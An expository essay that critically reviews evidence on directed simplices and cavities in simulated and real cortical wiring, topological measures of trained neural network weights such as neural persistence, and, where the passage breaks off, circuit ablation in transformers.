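The feedforward loop is a directed simplex of three units. Brain tissue also contains larger simplices, which neuroscientists often call cliques, and these can enclose cavities. Most of the evidence on what they do comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue cell by cell. There is fairly good evidence that neurons in large simplices tend to fire together, but much weaker evidence that the simplices themselves cause this. There is almost no evidence that cavities have any effect.

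### Simplices in a simulated piece of cortex

In *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* (2017), Reimann, Nolte and colleagues analysed a digital reconstruction of a small piece of rat neocortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections. An earlier project had built it from measurements of cell shapes, cell densities and the heights of the cortical layers. The procedure is partly random, so the team could generate many versions. They used 42, seven for each of five rats and seven for the average rat.

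The versions contained directed simplices up to dimension 6 or 7, which are groups of seven or eight neurons, and as many as 80 million simplices of dimension 3. To see how unusual that is, suppose that N = 31,146 neurons connect entirely at random, and that each possible connection exists with probability p = 0.00825, which gives the same 8 million connections. The expected number of directed simplices of dimension k is about

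N^(k+1) × p^(k(k+1)/2),

because there are about N^(k+1) ways to pick k+1 neurons in order, and all k(k+1)/2 connections between them must exist. This comes to about 300,000 simplices of dimension 3, about 43 of dimension 4, and 0.00005 of dimension 5. A uniformly random network of this size would almost certainly have no group of six.

A uniformly random network is a weak null model because it doesn't account for where the neurons are, so Reimann and colleagues also used two stricter ones. All three controls have the same number of neurons and connections as the reconstruction.

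| Network | What else it keeps | Cavities |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Nothing | None above dimension 3 |
| Random contacts | Neurons' shapes and positions; it picks at random among the places where an axon passes within a micrometre of a dendrite | None above dimension 3 |
| Type and distance | How often each of 55 cell types connects to each other type, and over what distances | None above dimension 4 |
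| Reconstruction | | Dimension 5 in every version |

The reconstruction had far more simplices than any control in every dimension above 1, and the gap widened with dimension. The difference in cavities adds less evidence than it seems to, because a cavity of dimension 5 needs walls made of simplices of dimension 5. The uniform control had almost none of those, so it could not have had the cavities either.

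For the full wiring, Reimann and colleagues could compute only two of the Betti numbers, β0 and β5. Computing a Betti number requires matrices with a row or column for every simplex in neighbouring dimensions, and with millions of simplices in dimensions 2 and 3, β1, β2, β3 and β4 required too much computation. The Euler characteristic, which needs only the simplex counts, gives partial information about these four. β2 and β4 enter it with a plus sign and β1 and β3 with a minus sign, so it can exceed β0 − β5 only if β2 or β4 is above zero. The team concluded that at least one of the two must be. They think it highly likely that all four are, but nobody has counted those cavities.

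The team also looked for simplices in slices of real cortex from young rats. In 55 experiments, they recorded from up to 12 neurons at once and tested which ones drove which. They found a substantial number of simplices up to dimension 3 and one of dimension 4. When they sampled the simulated circuit in the same way, they found somewhat fewer, so the model probably doesn't exaggerate the number of small simplices. The experiments couldn't show the large ones, which would require recording from many more cells.

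### Is the surplus a by-product of how neurons grow?

The simplices in the reconstructed circuit arose from anatomical rules, without any training. Reimann and colleagues trace the surplus to the detailed shapes of the neurons, and suggest that the way axons and dendrites branch is a crucial factor. The number of simplices a neuron belongs to also depends heavily on how many connections it has, which depends on the size of the cell. Simplices could still be useful, since evolution could have favoured the shapes that produce them, but the surplus in this circuit does not need a functional explanation.

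In *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes*, published online in December 2024, Egas Santander and colleagues broadened the comparison with simpler networks by counting simplices in the worm *C. elegans*, a fly larva, a piece of mouse cortex and the Blue Brain model of rat cortex. One null model shuffled connections while keeping each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections approximately the same. The match was not exact because shuffling created a few duplicate connections, which had to be removed. Another null model, applied only to the two cortical networks, made the probability of a connection fall exponentially with distance. Every real network had more simplices than its controls in every dimension above 1.

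Egas Santander and colleagues conclude that neither distance nor the uneven spread of connections fully explains the surplus. This is right for each property separately, but none of these null models keeps both. A network where a few neurons have very many connections and neighbours also connect preferentially could have far more simplices than a network with only one of these features. The type-and-distance control from 2017 comes closer to keeping both, because it preserves each connection's sending neuron and changes only the receiving one.

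A different kind of control starts from neurons' shapes. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, describe a model of 4.2 million rat neurons that places synapses where branches of different cells come close, subject to some biological rules. They argue that connection probabilities cannot reproduce the higher-order structure of cortex, even when they depend on distance. Because the model includes shape but no learning, it can help separate the effects of the two on real wiring.

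### Neurons that fire together

To test whether simplices are related to activity, Reimann and colleagues (2017) simulated the circuit's responses to nine patterns of input. The inputs were spike trains that other researchers had recorded from the thalamus, the brain's main relay for the senses, in anaesthetised rats whose whiskers moved over textures. For each neuron, the team averaged the responses to 30 repetitions of each five-second stimulus into a histogram of firing over time. They then correlated the histograms of every connected pair of neurons.

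The correlation tended to rise with the number and dimension of the simplices that a connection belonged to. Connections that were part of no larger simplex had below-average correlations, while those in just one simplex of dimension 5 or 6 had correlations well above average. But among connections in triangles that belonged to no larger simplex, the correlation at first fell as the number of such triangles increased.

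The correlation between two neurons also depended on their positions in the simplex. In a six-neuron simplex numbered from 1 (the source) to 6 (the sink), neurons 5 and 6 share four inputs from inside the simplex and have no indirect route between them. Neurons 1 and 6 share no inputs from inside it, but neuron 1 can reach neuron 6 indirectly through the other four as well as directly. Neurons 1 and 2 have neither shared inputs nor indirect routes. Neurons 5 and 6 were the most correlated, while neurons 1 and 6 were about as correlated as neurons 1 and 2. Reimann and colleagues infer that shared input does more than indirect connections to make neurons fire together.

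This finding is convincing, but simplices may not be needed to explain it. Neurons 5 and 6 should tend to fire together because they receive the same four inputs, whether or not those four neurons are connected to one another, as they must be in a simplex. To isolate the effect of the simplex, one would have to compare pairs with the same number of shared inputs, some inside large simplices and some not. The team reports no such comparison.

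Shared input from outside the circuit could also cause the correlations. Averaging over repetitions removes much of the trial-to-trial variation and leaves the response that the stimulus reliably produces. Two neurons that receive input from the same thalamic fibres will therefore have similar histograms, even if neither affects the other. Nearby neurons are more likely to share fibres and to connect to each other. The correlations are good evidence for the third rung of the ladder, that simplex membership *predicts* activity in this model.

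### Cavities that form and collapse

The results on cavities come from the graphs of active connections described in the first section. The team made one graph for every 5 milliseconds of simulated activity, and counted a connection as active if the receiving neuron fired within 10 milliseconds of the sending neuron. These graphs have far fewer connections than the full wiring, so the team could calculate β1 and β3 for them.

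About 50 milliseconds after a stimulus began, many one-dimensional cavities appeared, followed by two- and three-dimensional ones. The number of one-dimensional cavities began to fall while the number of three-dimensional ones was still rising, and then the whole structure collapsed. The sequence took about 100 milliseconds. It was similar for all the stimuli and for circuits based on different rats, although more synchronous input produced more cavities.

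A rise and fall in activity could produce a sequence like this even if the cavities had no function. In the four-unit network from the first section, the fourth connection created a cavity and the fifth filled it. A wave of activity that switches on more connections will likewise tend to create loops and then fill some of them. Reimann and colleagues did check that active connections formed more *simplices* than the same number of connections picked at random from the wiring. The equivalent check for cavities would compare the whole sequence with one made from randomly picked connections.

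The paper ends with a conjecture that the brain may process a stimulus by binding neurons into larger and larger simplices, possibly to represent its features, and by binding the simplices into cavities, "possibly to represent the *associations* between the features". The results give this little support. The number of cavities followed much the same course whatever the stimulus was, so it is of little use for identifying which features were present. Different stimuli might still produce different cavities, but the counts can't show that.

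Henry Markram, who directed the project, was bolder in *Blue Brain Team Discovers a Multi-Dimensional Universe in Brain Networks*, a 2017 article on the blog of the journal's publisher, where he speculated that memories "may be 'hiding' in high-dimensional cavities". The simulated circuit had no learning in it and the team didn't test memory, so the remark has no evidence behind it. He also mentions structures with up to eleven dimensions in some networks, but the reconstructed circuits in the paper reach only 6 or 7.

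The team also never added or removed a cavity while keeping the simpler properties of the wiring fixed, so the 2017 results can't show that cavities influence activity.

### Rewiring the circuit

Egas Santander and colleagues did change the wiring. They used 26,567 excitatory neurons, and the 6.7 million connections between them, from the same Blue Brain model as the 2017 study. They hypothesized that large simplices make neurons more *reliable*, meaning that a neuron responds in much the same way each time a stimulus is repeated. The model's responses vary between repetitions because its synapses, like real ones, sometimes fail at random.

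To measure reliability, they ran the same sequence of stimuli ten times with different random seeds. They smoothed each neuron's spikes over time, subtracted the average, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of runs, which is 1 for identical responses. A neuron's reliability is the average over all 45 pairs. Leaving out the smoothing for simplicity, suppose a neuron fires 2, 0, 0 and 2 spikes in four time intervals on one run, and 2, 0, 2 and 0 on another. Subtracting the average of 1 gives (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The products of the matching entries add to zero, so the similarity is 0, even though the neuron fired four spikes on each run.

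They rewired the circuit in four ways. Two of the four involve reciprocal connections, in which two neurons each drive the other.

| Rewiring | What changed | Random control | Mean reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify everything | One of five random models replaced the excitatory wiring, from a uniform probability to one that depends on depth and relative position | None | Fell |
| Remove reciprocal connections | One direction deleted, first in the largest simplices and in the last version everywhere | Same number of reciprocal connections removed at random, except in the last version | Fell |
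| Add reciprocal connections | Their number in simplices multiplied by about 2, 3, 4, 5 or 8 | Same number of connections added at random | Rose |
| Add simplices | 100,000 to 670,000 connections moved to join neurons that belong to many large simplices | None | Rose |

Reducing complexity always lowered mean reliability, and increasing complexity always raised it. The distribution of firing rates stayed about the same, so the neurons had not simply become less or more active. The random controls for reciprocal connections gave substantially different results from the targeted changes, which shows that the placement of connections matters. In the most extreme case, multiplying the number of reciprocal connections in simplices by eight pushed the whole circuit into synchronous firing, whereas adding as many connections at random raised reliability and activity only moderately.

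The most informative result is that even an extreme increase in simplex counts raised mean reliability by less than 1%. Egas Santander and colleagues take this as a sign that large simplices don't increase reliability on their own. They think simplices accompany some other structural effect that does, so counting simplices is a convenient way to measure that effect. This claim is considerably more modest than the 2017 conjecture, which came from much the same group.

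Most of the changes were statistically significant, but significance was easy to reach. The test compared 26,567 neurons before and after each change, so it could detect very small shifts. It also treated those neurons as independent observations, although they belonged to one circuit and received the same stimuli.

It is also hard to say which feature of the wiring was responsible. The first kind of rewiring changed almost every connection and drew new strengths and delays for the synapses, so the drop in reliability could have many causes. The fourth kind favoured neurons that were already in many simplices. Those neurons generally have many connections, so the rewiring probably gave the best-connected neurons even more. A control that gave the same neurons the same number of extra connections without creating simplices would help to separate the effect of simplices from the effect of extra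 connections.

Reciprocal connections are especially hard to separate from simplices because adding them inside a simplex steeply raises the simplex count without adding neurons. If all three connections of a feedforward loop become reciprocal, the same three neurons can be ordered in six ways, and each order counts as a separate simplex. Six neurons connected this way can be ordered in 720 ways.

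Reciprocal connections also affect the cavities. In the directed flag complex, A→B and B→A are two separate edges between the same two points, so a reciprocal pair on its own encloses a loop (β1 = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1). If A and B both drive a third neuron C, two triangles fill the loop. Whether adding a reciprocal connection creates a cavity therefore depends on the neurons around it. Egas Santander and colleagues measured complexity by counting simplices and reciprocal connections. Any change to the cavities in their rewired circuits was a side effect, and the results can't be attributed to it.

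A cleaner experiment would compare two circuits that differ only in their simplices. But nobody knows how to build sparse random networks with a prescribed surplus of simplices, or how to fix the number of reciprocal connections at the same time. It is easier to move the reciprocal connections around while roughly preserving the number of simplices, as two of the null models in the same paper do. The team used these models only to study the wiring, but simulating activity in them would show how much of the effect depends on where the reciprocal connections are.

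Using the same model, Egas Santander and colleagues measured the complexity of each neuron's neighbourhood, meaning the neuron and everything connected to it, by how far its simplex counts departed from those of a randomised version. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish eight stimuli using the activity of selected neighbourhoods. The least complex neighbourhoods allowed the same or better accuracy with fewer neurons. This would make sense if neurons in large simplices tend to fire together, because they would then repeat much of the same information. The team suggest that the complex parts of the network make responses steadier, while the simpler parts carry information more efficiently. The claim about steadier responses rests on the small effects of rewiring, and the claim about efficiency fits poorly with the idea that large simplices are where the cortex represents the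 features of a stimulus.

### Wiring traced in a mouse

All the activity described so far is simulated. The best test in real tissue uses MICrONS, a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex from electron-microscope images. Before slicing the tissue, researchers recorded the activity of some of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so both wiring and activity are available for those neurons.

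In *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*, Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024) searched 15 overlapping blocks of this tissue, each with about 14,300 excitatory neurons. They found simplices up to dimension 7, including 1,093 of dimension 6 in the central block. Uniformly random wiring produced none above dimension 3, and a control with distance-dependent connections had significantly fewer simplices than the real tissue.

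Errors in the reconstruction are unlikely to explain this. Software traced most of the connections, and checks estimated that it found 89% of real synapses. The team calculates that the software would have had to miss at least 94% of connections to produce the simplices by accident. The main patterns were also as strong or stronger among the few neurons that people checked by hand.

The rat model with realistic cell shapes also had a surplus of simplices, but above dimension 4 the mouse cortex had more. Cell shape therefore seems to explain part of the surplus, and something else, such as learning, may explain the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the model represents a young rat's touch cortex, while the data come from an adult mouse's visual cortex. Moving 1.2% of the model's excitatory connections, by a rule that imitates learning and favours large simplices, significantly raised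 its simplex counts.

The recorded activity agrees with the 2017 simulation. Connected neurons were more correlated than unconnected ones, and the correlation was higher still if their connection belonged to a simplex of dimension above 4 or lay at the sink end of one. Egas Santander and colleagues also report that neurons in larger simplices followed the activity of the whole population more closely and responded more reliably to repeated videos. Their recordings covered only about 2% of the neurons in the volume at a time, too few to test the claim about economical coding.

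Across all neurons, in both the mouse and the model, a neuron's reliability had a negligible correlation with the complexity of its neighbourhood. The team did find a significant difference between the 100 most and 100 least complex neighbourhoods. According to the text, neurons at the centre of the most complex ones were more reliable, but a figure caption gives the opposite result.

It is also harder to show that wiring shapes activity in a living animal than in the simulation. The simulated wiring was in place before any activity occurred, so the activity couldn't have shaped it. In the mouse, neurons that fire together may strengthen and keep their connections, and so end up in the same simplices. Reimann and colleagues cite evidence, from simulations and from this dataset, that such changes favour connections in many large simplices. The correlation in the mouse could therefore arise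 because activity shapes wiring, because wiring shapes activity, or both. Nobody has tested this by altering the simplices in a living cortex.

The most novel results in the mouse concern inhibitory neurons, which suppress other neurons' activity. Large simplices overlap heavily at the source end, so a few source neurons feed into a larger number of neurons near the sink. Across simplices of dimension 6, there were about four times as many different neurons at the sink as at the source. Inhibitory neurons mostly received input from neurons near the source and sent output to those near the sink. Both patterns almost disappeared when the team looked at single connections instead of large simplices, and the distance control didn't reproduce them.

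Reimann and colleagues found the large simplices using excitatory neurons alone, but the simplices also predicted where the inhibitory connections go. This is good evidence that large simplices reflect a real feature of how cortex is organised. Reimann and colleagues suggest that the inhibition makes different groups of sink neurons compete. They inferred this from the number of paths between neurons and did not measure how strongly the inhibition acts, so the competition is still a hypothesis about activity.

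### Loops between regions of the human brain

The only recent work here that centers on loops studies the brain at a much coarser scale. In network control theory, researchers treat the brain as a system that outside input can steer from one state to another, and ask which regions should receive the input. They usually pick the regions with the strongest connections. In the August 2026 preprint *Persistent Homology Broadens the Controllable Subspace in Human Structural Connectomes*, Sale, Coraggio and colleagues instead picked regions that take part in many long-lived loops (one-dimensional cavities).

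The wiring comes from measurements. Diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave estimates of the connections in 70 healthy adults, with the brain divided into 68, 114 or 219 regions. It can't show the direction of a connection, and it sometimes reports connections that don't exist. Everything about control comes from a model, in which the regions' activity x changes according to

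dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where A is a matrix made from the wiring, B marks the regions that receive input, and u is the input. Nobody stimulated a brain or compared the predictions with recorded activity.

In this model, the average energy needed differed by only about 0.2% between the two ways of picking regions. This is weak evidence about loops, because almost any choice of regions would have done about as well. When the brain was divided into 68 regions, 96% of randomly chosen sets of three came within 5% of the lowest energy the team found.

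The two choices differed more in how many directions of change they made accessible. Sale and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which is 1 if all the control lies in one direction and equals the number of regions if control is spread evenly over all directions. With two directions, an even split gives 2 and a 90–10 split gives about 1.4. Regions picked by loops had an effective rank 0.8 to 1.0 higher on average, and the difference was positive in all 70 people. This advantage is small, about one extra dimension out of a possible 68 to 219. It disappeared or reversed when activity in the model was set to die away very quickly, but it came back when the team considered control over a limited time.

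It isn't clear that the loops are responsible. A cavity has no definite list of members, so Sale and colleagues had to choose a set of edges to represent each one, and they tried three ways. With 15 regions receiving input, the typical advantage in effective rank was 5.74 for the widely spread sets of edges in their main analysis, 2.62 for a more compact choice, and 0.53 for the shortest loop around each cavity. The cavities were the same in all three cases, but different regions counted as part of them, and the advantage shrank as the selection came to resemble the best-connected regions.

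Sale and colleagues point out that the shortest loops tend to run through those hubs, which reduces the contrast between the two methods. But the numbers would also fit a simpler explanation, that the advantage comes from avoiding hubs and spreading the input more widely. Sale and colleagues cite earlier work in which widely spread sets of regions did better than clustered hubs. To test whether the loops contribute to the advantage, one could compare the loop-based choice with equally spread-out regions of similar connection strength, and the real connectomes with randomised ones.

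## Does the topology of a trained network's weights say what the network does?

The brain studies had to rely on estimated wiring, small samples of cells or simulations. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight exactly and train hundreds of copies for comparison. Several groups have used this to look for topological measures that reflect what a network has learned. The measures detect real differences between networks, but simpler properties of the weights or activations explain some of these differences and may explain others.

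### Loops that training cannot change

As the first section explained, the layer sizes alone determine how many loops there are in the wiring of a fully connected layered network. For example, a network for recognising handwritten digits might have 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. It has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 connections and 894 units, so

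β1 = 79,400 − 894 + 1 = 78,507.

Training doesn't change this number, so a topological measure of what the network has learned has to depend on the weights. It can use a single threshold to separate strong connections from weak ones, or go through all thresholds in order, as persistent homology does.

### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, proposed a measure that ignores loops and records how the units on the two sides of a layer of connections join up. They take the absolute value of each weight and divide it by the largest in the network, so that every connection has a strength between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 1, each unit starts as a separate piece. They then add the connections from strongest to weakest. When a connection of strength w joins two pieces, one of them disappears, after a lifetime of 1 − w. A connection within a single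 piece only closes a loop and doesn't count. The last piece never disappears, so it gets a lifetime of 1. The neural persistence of the layer is

NP = √(1 + Σ(1 − w)²),

where the sum covers the connections that joined two pieces. Together these connections form the maximum spanning tree, which is the strongest set of connections that links all the units without a loop.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and connections of strength 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The first three connections join the four units into one piece, and the fourth closes a loop. The layer's neural persistence is √(1 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.25) = √1.29, or about 1.14. To compare layers of different sizes, Rieck and colleagues divide by √(n − 1), where n is the number of units. Here that is √3, which gives 0.66. They then average over the network's layers.

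In this example, all 24 ways of assigning the four strengths to the four connections give 1.14, because the connections form a ring and any three of them link all the units. The resulting networks can still compute different things.

The arrangement can matter in larger layers. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs, with connection strengths 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. If both weak connections lead to the same output, the strong ones form a ring among the other four units, and the last output joins at 0.1. Neural persistence is then √(1 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.81), or about 1.36. In every other arrangement the strong connections link all five units, and neural persistence is about 1.07. It is therefore higher when the strong weights are concentrated on a few units.

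Rieck and colleagues found that this measure distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones and from ones whose training had failed. It was also higher in networks trained with dropout (which randomly switches off units) or batch normalisation (which standardises the units' inputs). Both techniques often improve accuracy on new data.

Rieck and colleagues mainly used neural persistence to decide when to stop training. The usual method is to set some examples aside and stop when the error on them no longer falls. They instead stopped when neural persistence no longer rose, which doesn't require setting examples aside. They compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothes, under 625 combinations of settings. On average, their method stopped about half an epoch (half a pass through the training data) earlier and lost 0.08 percentage points of accuracy.

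Neural persistence did not predict how well a network performed. Rieck and colleagues gave small networks starting weights with unusually high neural persistence, then trained them to recognise ten kinds of clothing. Among the networks that ended with values between 0.90 and 0.95, accuracy ranged from 9.8%, about chance, to 86.3%. When neural persistence levels off, training may have settled, but the value doesn't show whether the network has learned anything or what it has learned.

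### Mostly the variance of the weights

Rieck and colleagues also tried a simpler summary of all the weights as a stopping signal. It never triggered, which they took as evidence that neural persistence contains information that the weights' overall size doesn't. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) tested this idea more thoroughly in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*. They trained 20 networks for each combination of 24 designs and three image datasets, then randomly rearranged the weights within each layer. This keeps the same set of values in each layer, and so the same variance, but destroys any pattern in which units have the strong weights.

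In single-layer networks, shuffling changed neural persistence a lot. These networks connect pixels directly to answers, and their strong weights are concentrated on the informative pixels. In deeper networks, a statistical test could distinguish the original values from the shuffled ones in 60 of 72 cases for the layer connected to the pixels. The test never found a difference in the later layers. With only 20 networks per test, it could have missed small effects, but the changes there were mostly below 0.02, about as much as neural persistence varies between training runs.

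Girrbach and colleagues then compared neural persistence with the variance of the weights, after dividing the weights by the largest one as before. Among networks with the same design and dataset, the logarithm of the variance accounted for 93% to 99.9% of the differences in neural persistence. Their mathematical analysis helps explain this relationship. The spanning tree always includes each unit's strongest connection, so neural persistence depends mainly on how large those connections are. When the variance is low, most weights are small compared with the largest one in the network, so a typical unit's strongest connection is also small and neural persistence is high.

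The variance also worked about as well as neural persistence. Using it to decide when to stop training made training last one to two epochs longer on average and gave very slightly higher accuracy. Both measures separated networks with dropout or batch normalisation from ordinary ones on the handwritten digits, but neither could on the clothing images. Girrbach and colleagues were also unable to reproduce the original early-stopping results, even with the original code and advice from Rieck's team, and suspect that differences in training explain this.

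Their alternative, deep graph persistence, standardises the weights in each layer by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that no layer dominates. It also considers whole paths from input to output instead of averaging over separate layers. For each pair of input and output, it finds the path whose weakest connection is as strong as possible, and uses the strength of that connection as the pair's score. If one path has connections of strength 0.9 and 0.3 and another has 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.5. The measure then applies the spanning-tree formula to these scores.

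Deep graph persistence no longer tracked the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether a network's weights alone are enough to judge how well it generalises.

They had more success with a version that multiplies each weight by the activity of the sending unit, which they used to detect corrupted images. It detected random noise added to batches of 100 colour photographs 51% of the time, compared with 31% for an earlier measure based on neural persistence and 19% for a method that uses only the network's outputs. It was worse than the other methods at detecting rotated or zoomed images.

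Much of the gain may come from standardising the weights rather than from following whole paths. On noisy digits, standardising alone raised the earlier measure's detection rate from 37% to 75%, and the full method reached 79%.

### Loops and interactions across layers

Loops that training can change require connections between layers that aren't adjacent. Watanabe and Yamana (2021), in *Topological Measurement of Deep Neural Networks Using Persistent Homology*, add these connections. They first give each existing connection its share of the receiving unit's total positive input weight, ignoring negative weights. If a unit has positive input weights of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. They then multiply the shares along a path to get the strength of the link between its two ends, so a path with shares of 0.75 and 0.4 gives a link of strength 0.3. With these links, three units in different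 layers can form a filled triangle, and β1 depends on the weights.

Watanabe and Yamana trained networks on different sets of digits and report that the loops reflect both the difficulty of the task and whether the network has more units than it needs. They assume that loops appear when a network combines features instead of detecting them one at a time. But training on fewer digits also means training on fewer images, so the amount of training could account for some of the difference. Loops vary with the task, but this doesn't show that the network uses them.

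In *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) aimed more narrowly to find which inputs a network combines. Two inputs interact if their effects can't be separated into a sum, as in the both-inputs-on unit from the first section. They add connections from strongest to weakest and track which inputs become linked to the output. A group of inputs is born when connections link it, and no other input, to the output, and it dies when another input joins. The gap between the connection-strength thresholds for birth and death contributes to the group's interaction strength. They do this for each hidden unit separately and add up the results.

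They tested the method on data from ten known formulas, so they knew which pairs of inputs really interacted. On average, the method scored an interacting pair higher than a non-interacting pair 95.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence about function than a link with dropout or training time, because it concerns a specific property of the formula that the network had to learn.

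It is only weak evidence for topology, though. An earlier method that uses the weights but no topology scored 95.1% on the same networks. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their groups of inputs are not a well-defined topological object, and that adding connections in this way amounts to building maximum spanning trees.

### Graphs of activity

Other researchers build graphs from which units are active together. According to Girrbach and colleagues, a 2020 study by Corneanu and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the topology of such graphs and how well networks generalise. In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) extend the approach to graphs with thousands of units. They run new images through a trained network, correlate the activity of every pair of hidden units in the fully connected layers, and use the absolute value of each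 correlation as the strength of that pair's connection.

They then divide the correlations into those in the maximum spanning tree and the rest, which they call cycles. They don't fill in triangles, so the number of cycles depends only on the number of units. Their network for handwritten digits has 192 hidden units and therefore 18,336 correlations, of which 191 are in the tree and 18,145 count as cycles. The measure consists of two sorted lists of correlations, and any information in it comes from the sizes of the correlations.

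For each of three image datasets, they trained 80 networks: 20 with dropout, 20 with batch normalisation, 20 with a penalty on large weights and 20 with none of these. They grouped the networks into four clusters by their sorted lists and measured purity, the share of networks that belong to the most common type in their cluster. Purity was 0.78 for the digits, 0.87 for the clothing images and 0.88 for colour photographs. When they clustered the networks by comparing the correlations unit by unit instead, purity was only 0.32 to 0.51.

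That unit-by-unit comparison was bound to do poorly, because hidden unit 5 in one network has no special relation to hidden unit 5 in another. A sorted list avoids this problem whether or not it is related to topology. A better control would be a single sorted list of all the correlations, without the division into tree and cycles, but Songdechakraiwut and Wu did not include one among their six comparison methods.

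The four types of network also had about the same average accuracy on each dataset. The correlations therefore indicate how a network was trained, and perhaps how it arrives at its answers, but in this experiment they didn't distinguish more accurate networks from less accurate ones.

In another experiment, Songdechakraiwut and Wu made a separate graph for each class of image, such as each digit, and clustered the graphs into ten groups. Purity, the share of graphs that belong to the most common class in their cluster, was between 0.46 and 0.57. The unit-by-unit comparison scored 0.15 to 0.26. The researchers give 0.1 as the score for random grouping, but the true figure is higher because purity always counts the most common class. The patterns of correlation carry information about the class, but the team did not intervene to test whether the networks use it.

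### Shuffling and rescaling

Two checks can rule out a topological measure of the weights as a description of what a network does. First, the measure should change when a trained network's weights are randomly shuffled, because shuffling almost always ruins the network's performance. Second, it should stay the same when the weights are rescaled in a way that preserves the network's function. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Multiplying its incoming weights and constant by a positive number c therefore multiplies its output by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels this exactly, so the network computes the same function as before.

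The small network from the first section shows how neural persistence performs on both. In that network, P is x + y, Q is on only when both inputs are on, and the output, P − 2Q, is the XOR of x and y.

| Version of the network | Computes XOR? | NP, first layer | NP, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| Q's incoming weights and constant doubled, outgoing weight halved | Yes | 1.12 | 1.22 |
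| P and Q swap outgoing weights | No | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| Q's outgoing weight changed from −2 to 2 | No | 1.32 | 1.12 |

Neural persistence changes in the one altered network that still computes XOR and stays the same in the two that don't. The swap has no effect because each layer has its own spanning tree, so it doesn't matter which hidden unit in one layer corresponds to which in the next. This is true for networks of any size, so reassigning all the outgoing weights of a large network's hidden units in this way would almost certainly make the network useless without changing its neural persistence. Rieck and colleagues describe their measure as invariant to scaling, but that only applies when all the weights are multiplied by the same number.

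The other measures have different weaknesses:

| Measure | If we shuffle weights | If we rescale one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neural persistence | Barely changes in later layers | Usually changes |
| Deep graph persistence | Can change | Usually changes |
| Watanabe and Yamana's loops | Can change, but the sizes of negative weights have no effect | Usually changes |
| Liu and colleagues' interaction strength | Can change | Usually changes |
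| Songdechakraiwut and Wu's activity graphs | Can change, but not if we shuffle only the output weights | Stays the same |

Both deep graph persistence and Liu and colleagues' method depend on the weakest connection in a path, which rescaling can alter. If a path has strengths 0.8 and 0.2, halving the first and doubling the second makes both 0.4, so the weakest connection becomes twice as strong although the network's function is the same. Standardising each layer protects deep graph persistence from this only when all the units in a layer are rescaled equally. Liu and colleagues prove that small changes in the weights have only small effects on their measure, but rescaling can change the weights a great deal.

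Negative weights are another difficulty. Changing the −2 in the XOR network to −1 makes it compute OR, but Watanabe and Yamana's method finds the same loops in both networks because it ignores negative weights. Liu and colleagues use absolute values, so their method can find interactions that cancel out. If we add a copy of Q to the XOR network with an outgoing weight of 2, the two copies cancel and the output is x + y, which has no interaction. Their method can still find one because both inputs remain strongly connected to the output through both copies.

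The activity graphs pass the rescaling check because multiplying a unit's activity by a positive number doesn't change its correlations. But they leave out the output units, so shuffling the final weights would ruin the network's answers without changing the graph. The graphs can show what information the hidden units carry, but not whether the output depends on it.

A measure that fails the rescaling check can still be useful. Ordinary training doesn't rescale units arbitrarily, so the sizes of the weights may still reflect how training is going. For measures based on weights, one could also remove the ambiguity in advance by rescaling every hidden unit so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1, and adjusting its outgoing weights to match. Any remaining difference between two networks could not come from this kind of rescaling, although it could still come from the variance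 of the weights.

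## How can ablation and patching show that a named circuit does a job?

Rescaling a unit in a way that preserves the network's function can change topological measures of the weights, but it doesn't change the effect of ablating that unit. Interventions therefore avoid this problem, but they require researchers to name what they are testing. This is usually a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out a particular behaviour.

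Most of this work uses transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers, small feedforward networks, process each token separately. Both add their results to the stream, so each component can in principle influence every later one. At the end, the transformer uses the stream to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

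Researchers first tried to understand attention heads by looking at which tokens they attend to. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review why that wasn't enough. Removing some heads that attended strongly to particular tokens made little difference, and very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction.

### Choosing a behaviour, a circuit and a replacement value

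An experimenter first chooses a behaviour and a way to score it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) includes the example prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". The next two digits should be above 73, so the score compares the probability of later years with that of earlier ones.

The next step is to list the circuit's nodes and edges. Shi and colleagues treat each attention head and each MLP layer as a node, while other researchers use single neurons. This choice affects how strong the claim is, because a whole layer can belong to a circuit even if most of what it does is irrelevant to the behaviour.

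The experimenter also has to choose what replaces an ablated value. The XOR network from the first section shows how much this choice can matter. Its output is P − 2Q, where P is the sum of the two inputs and Q is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The table shows the average error over the four possible inputs when we replace Q.

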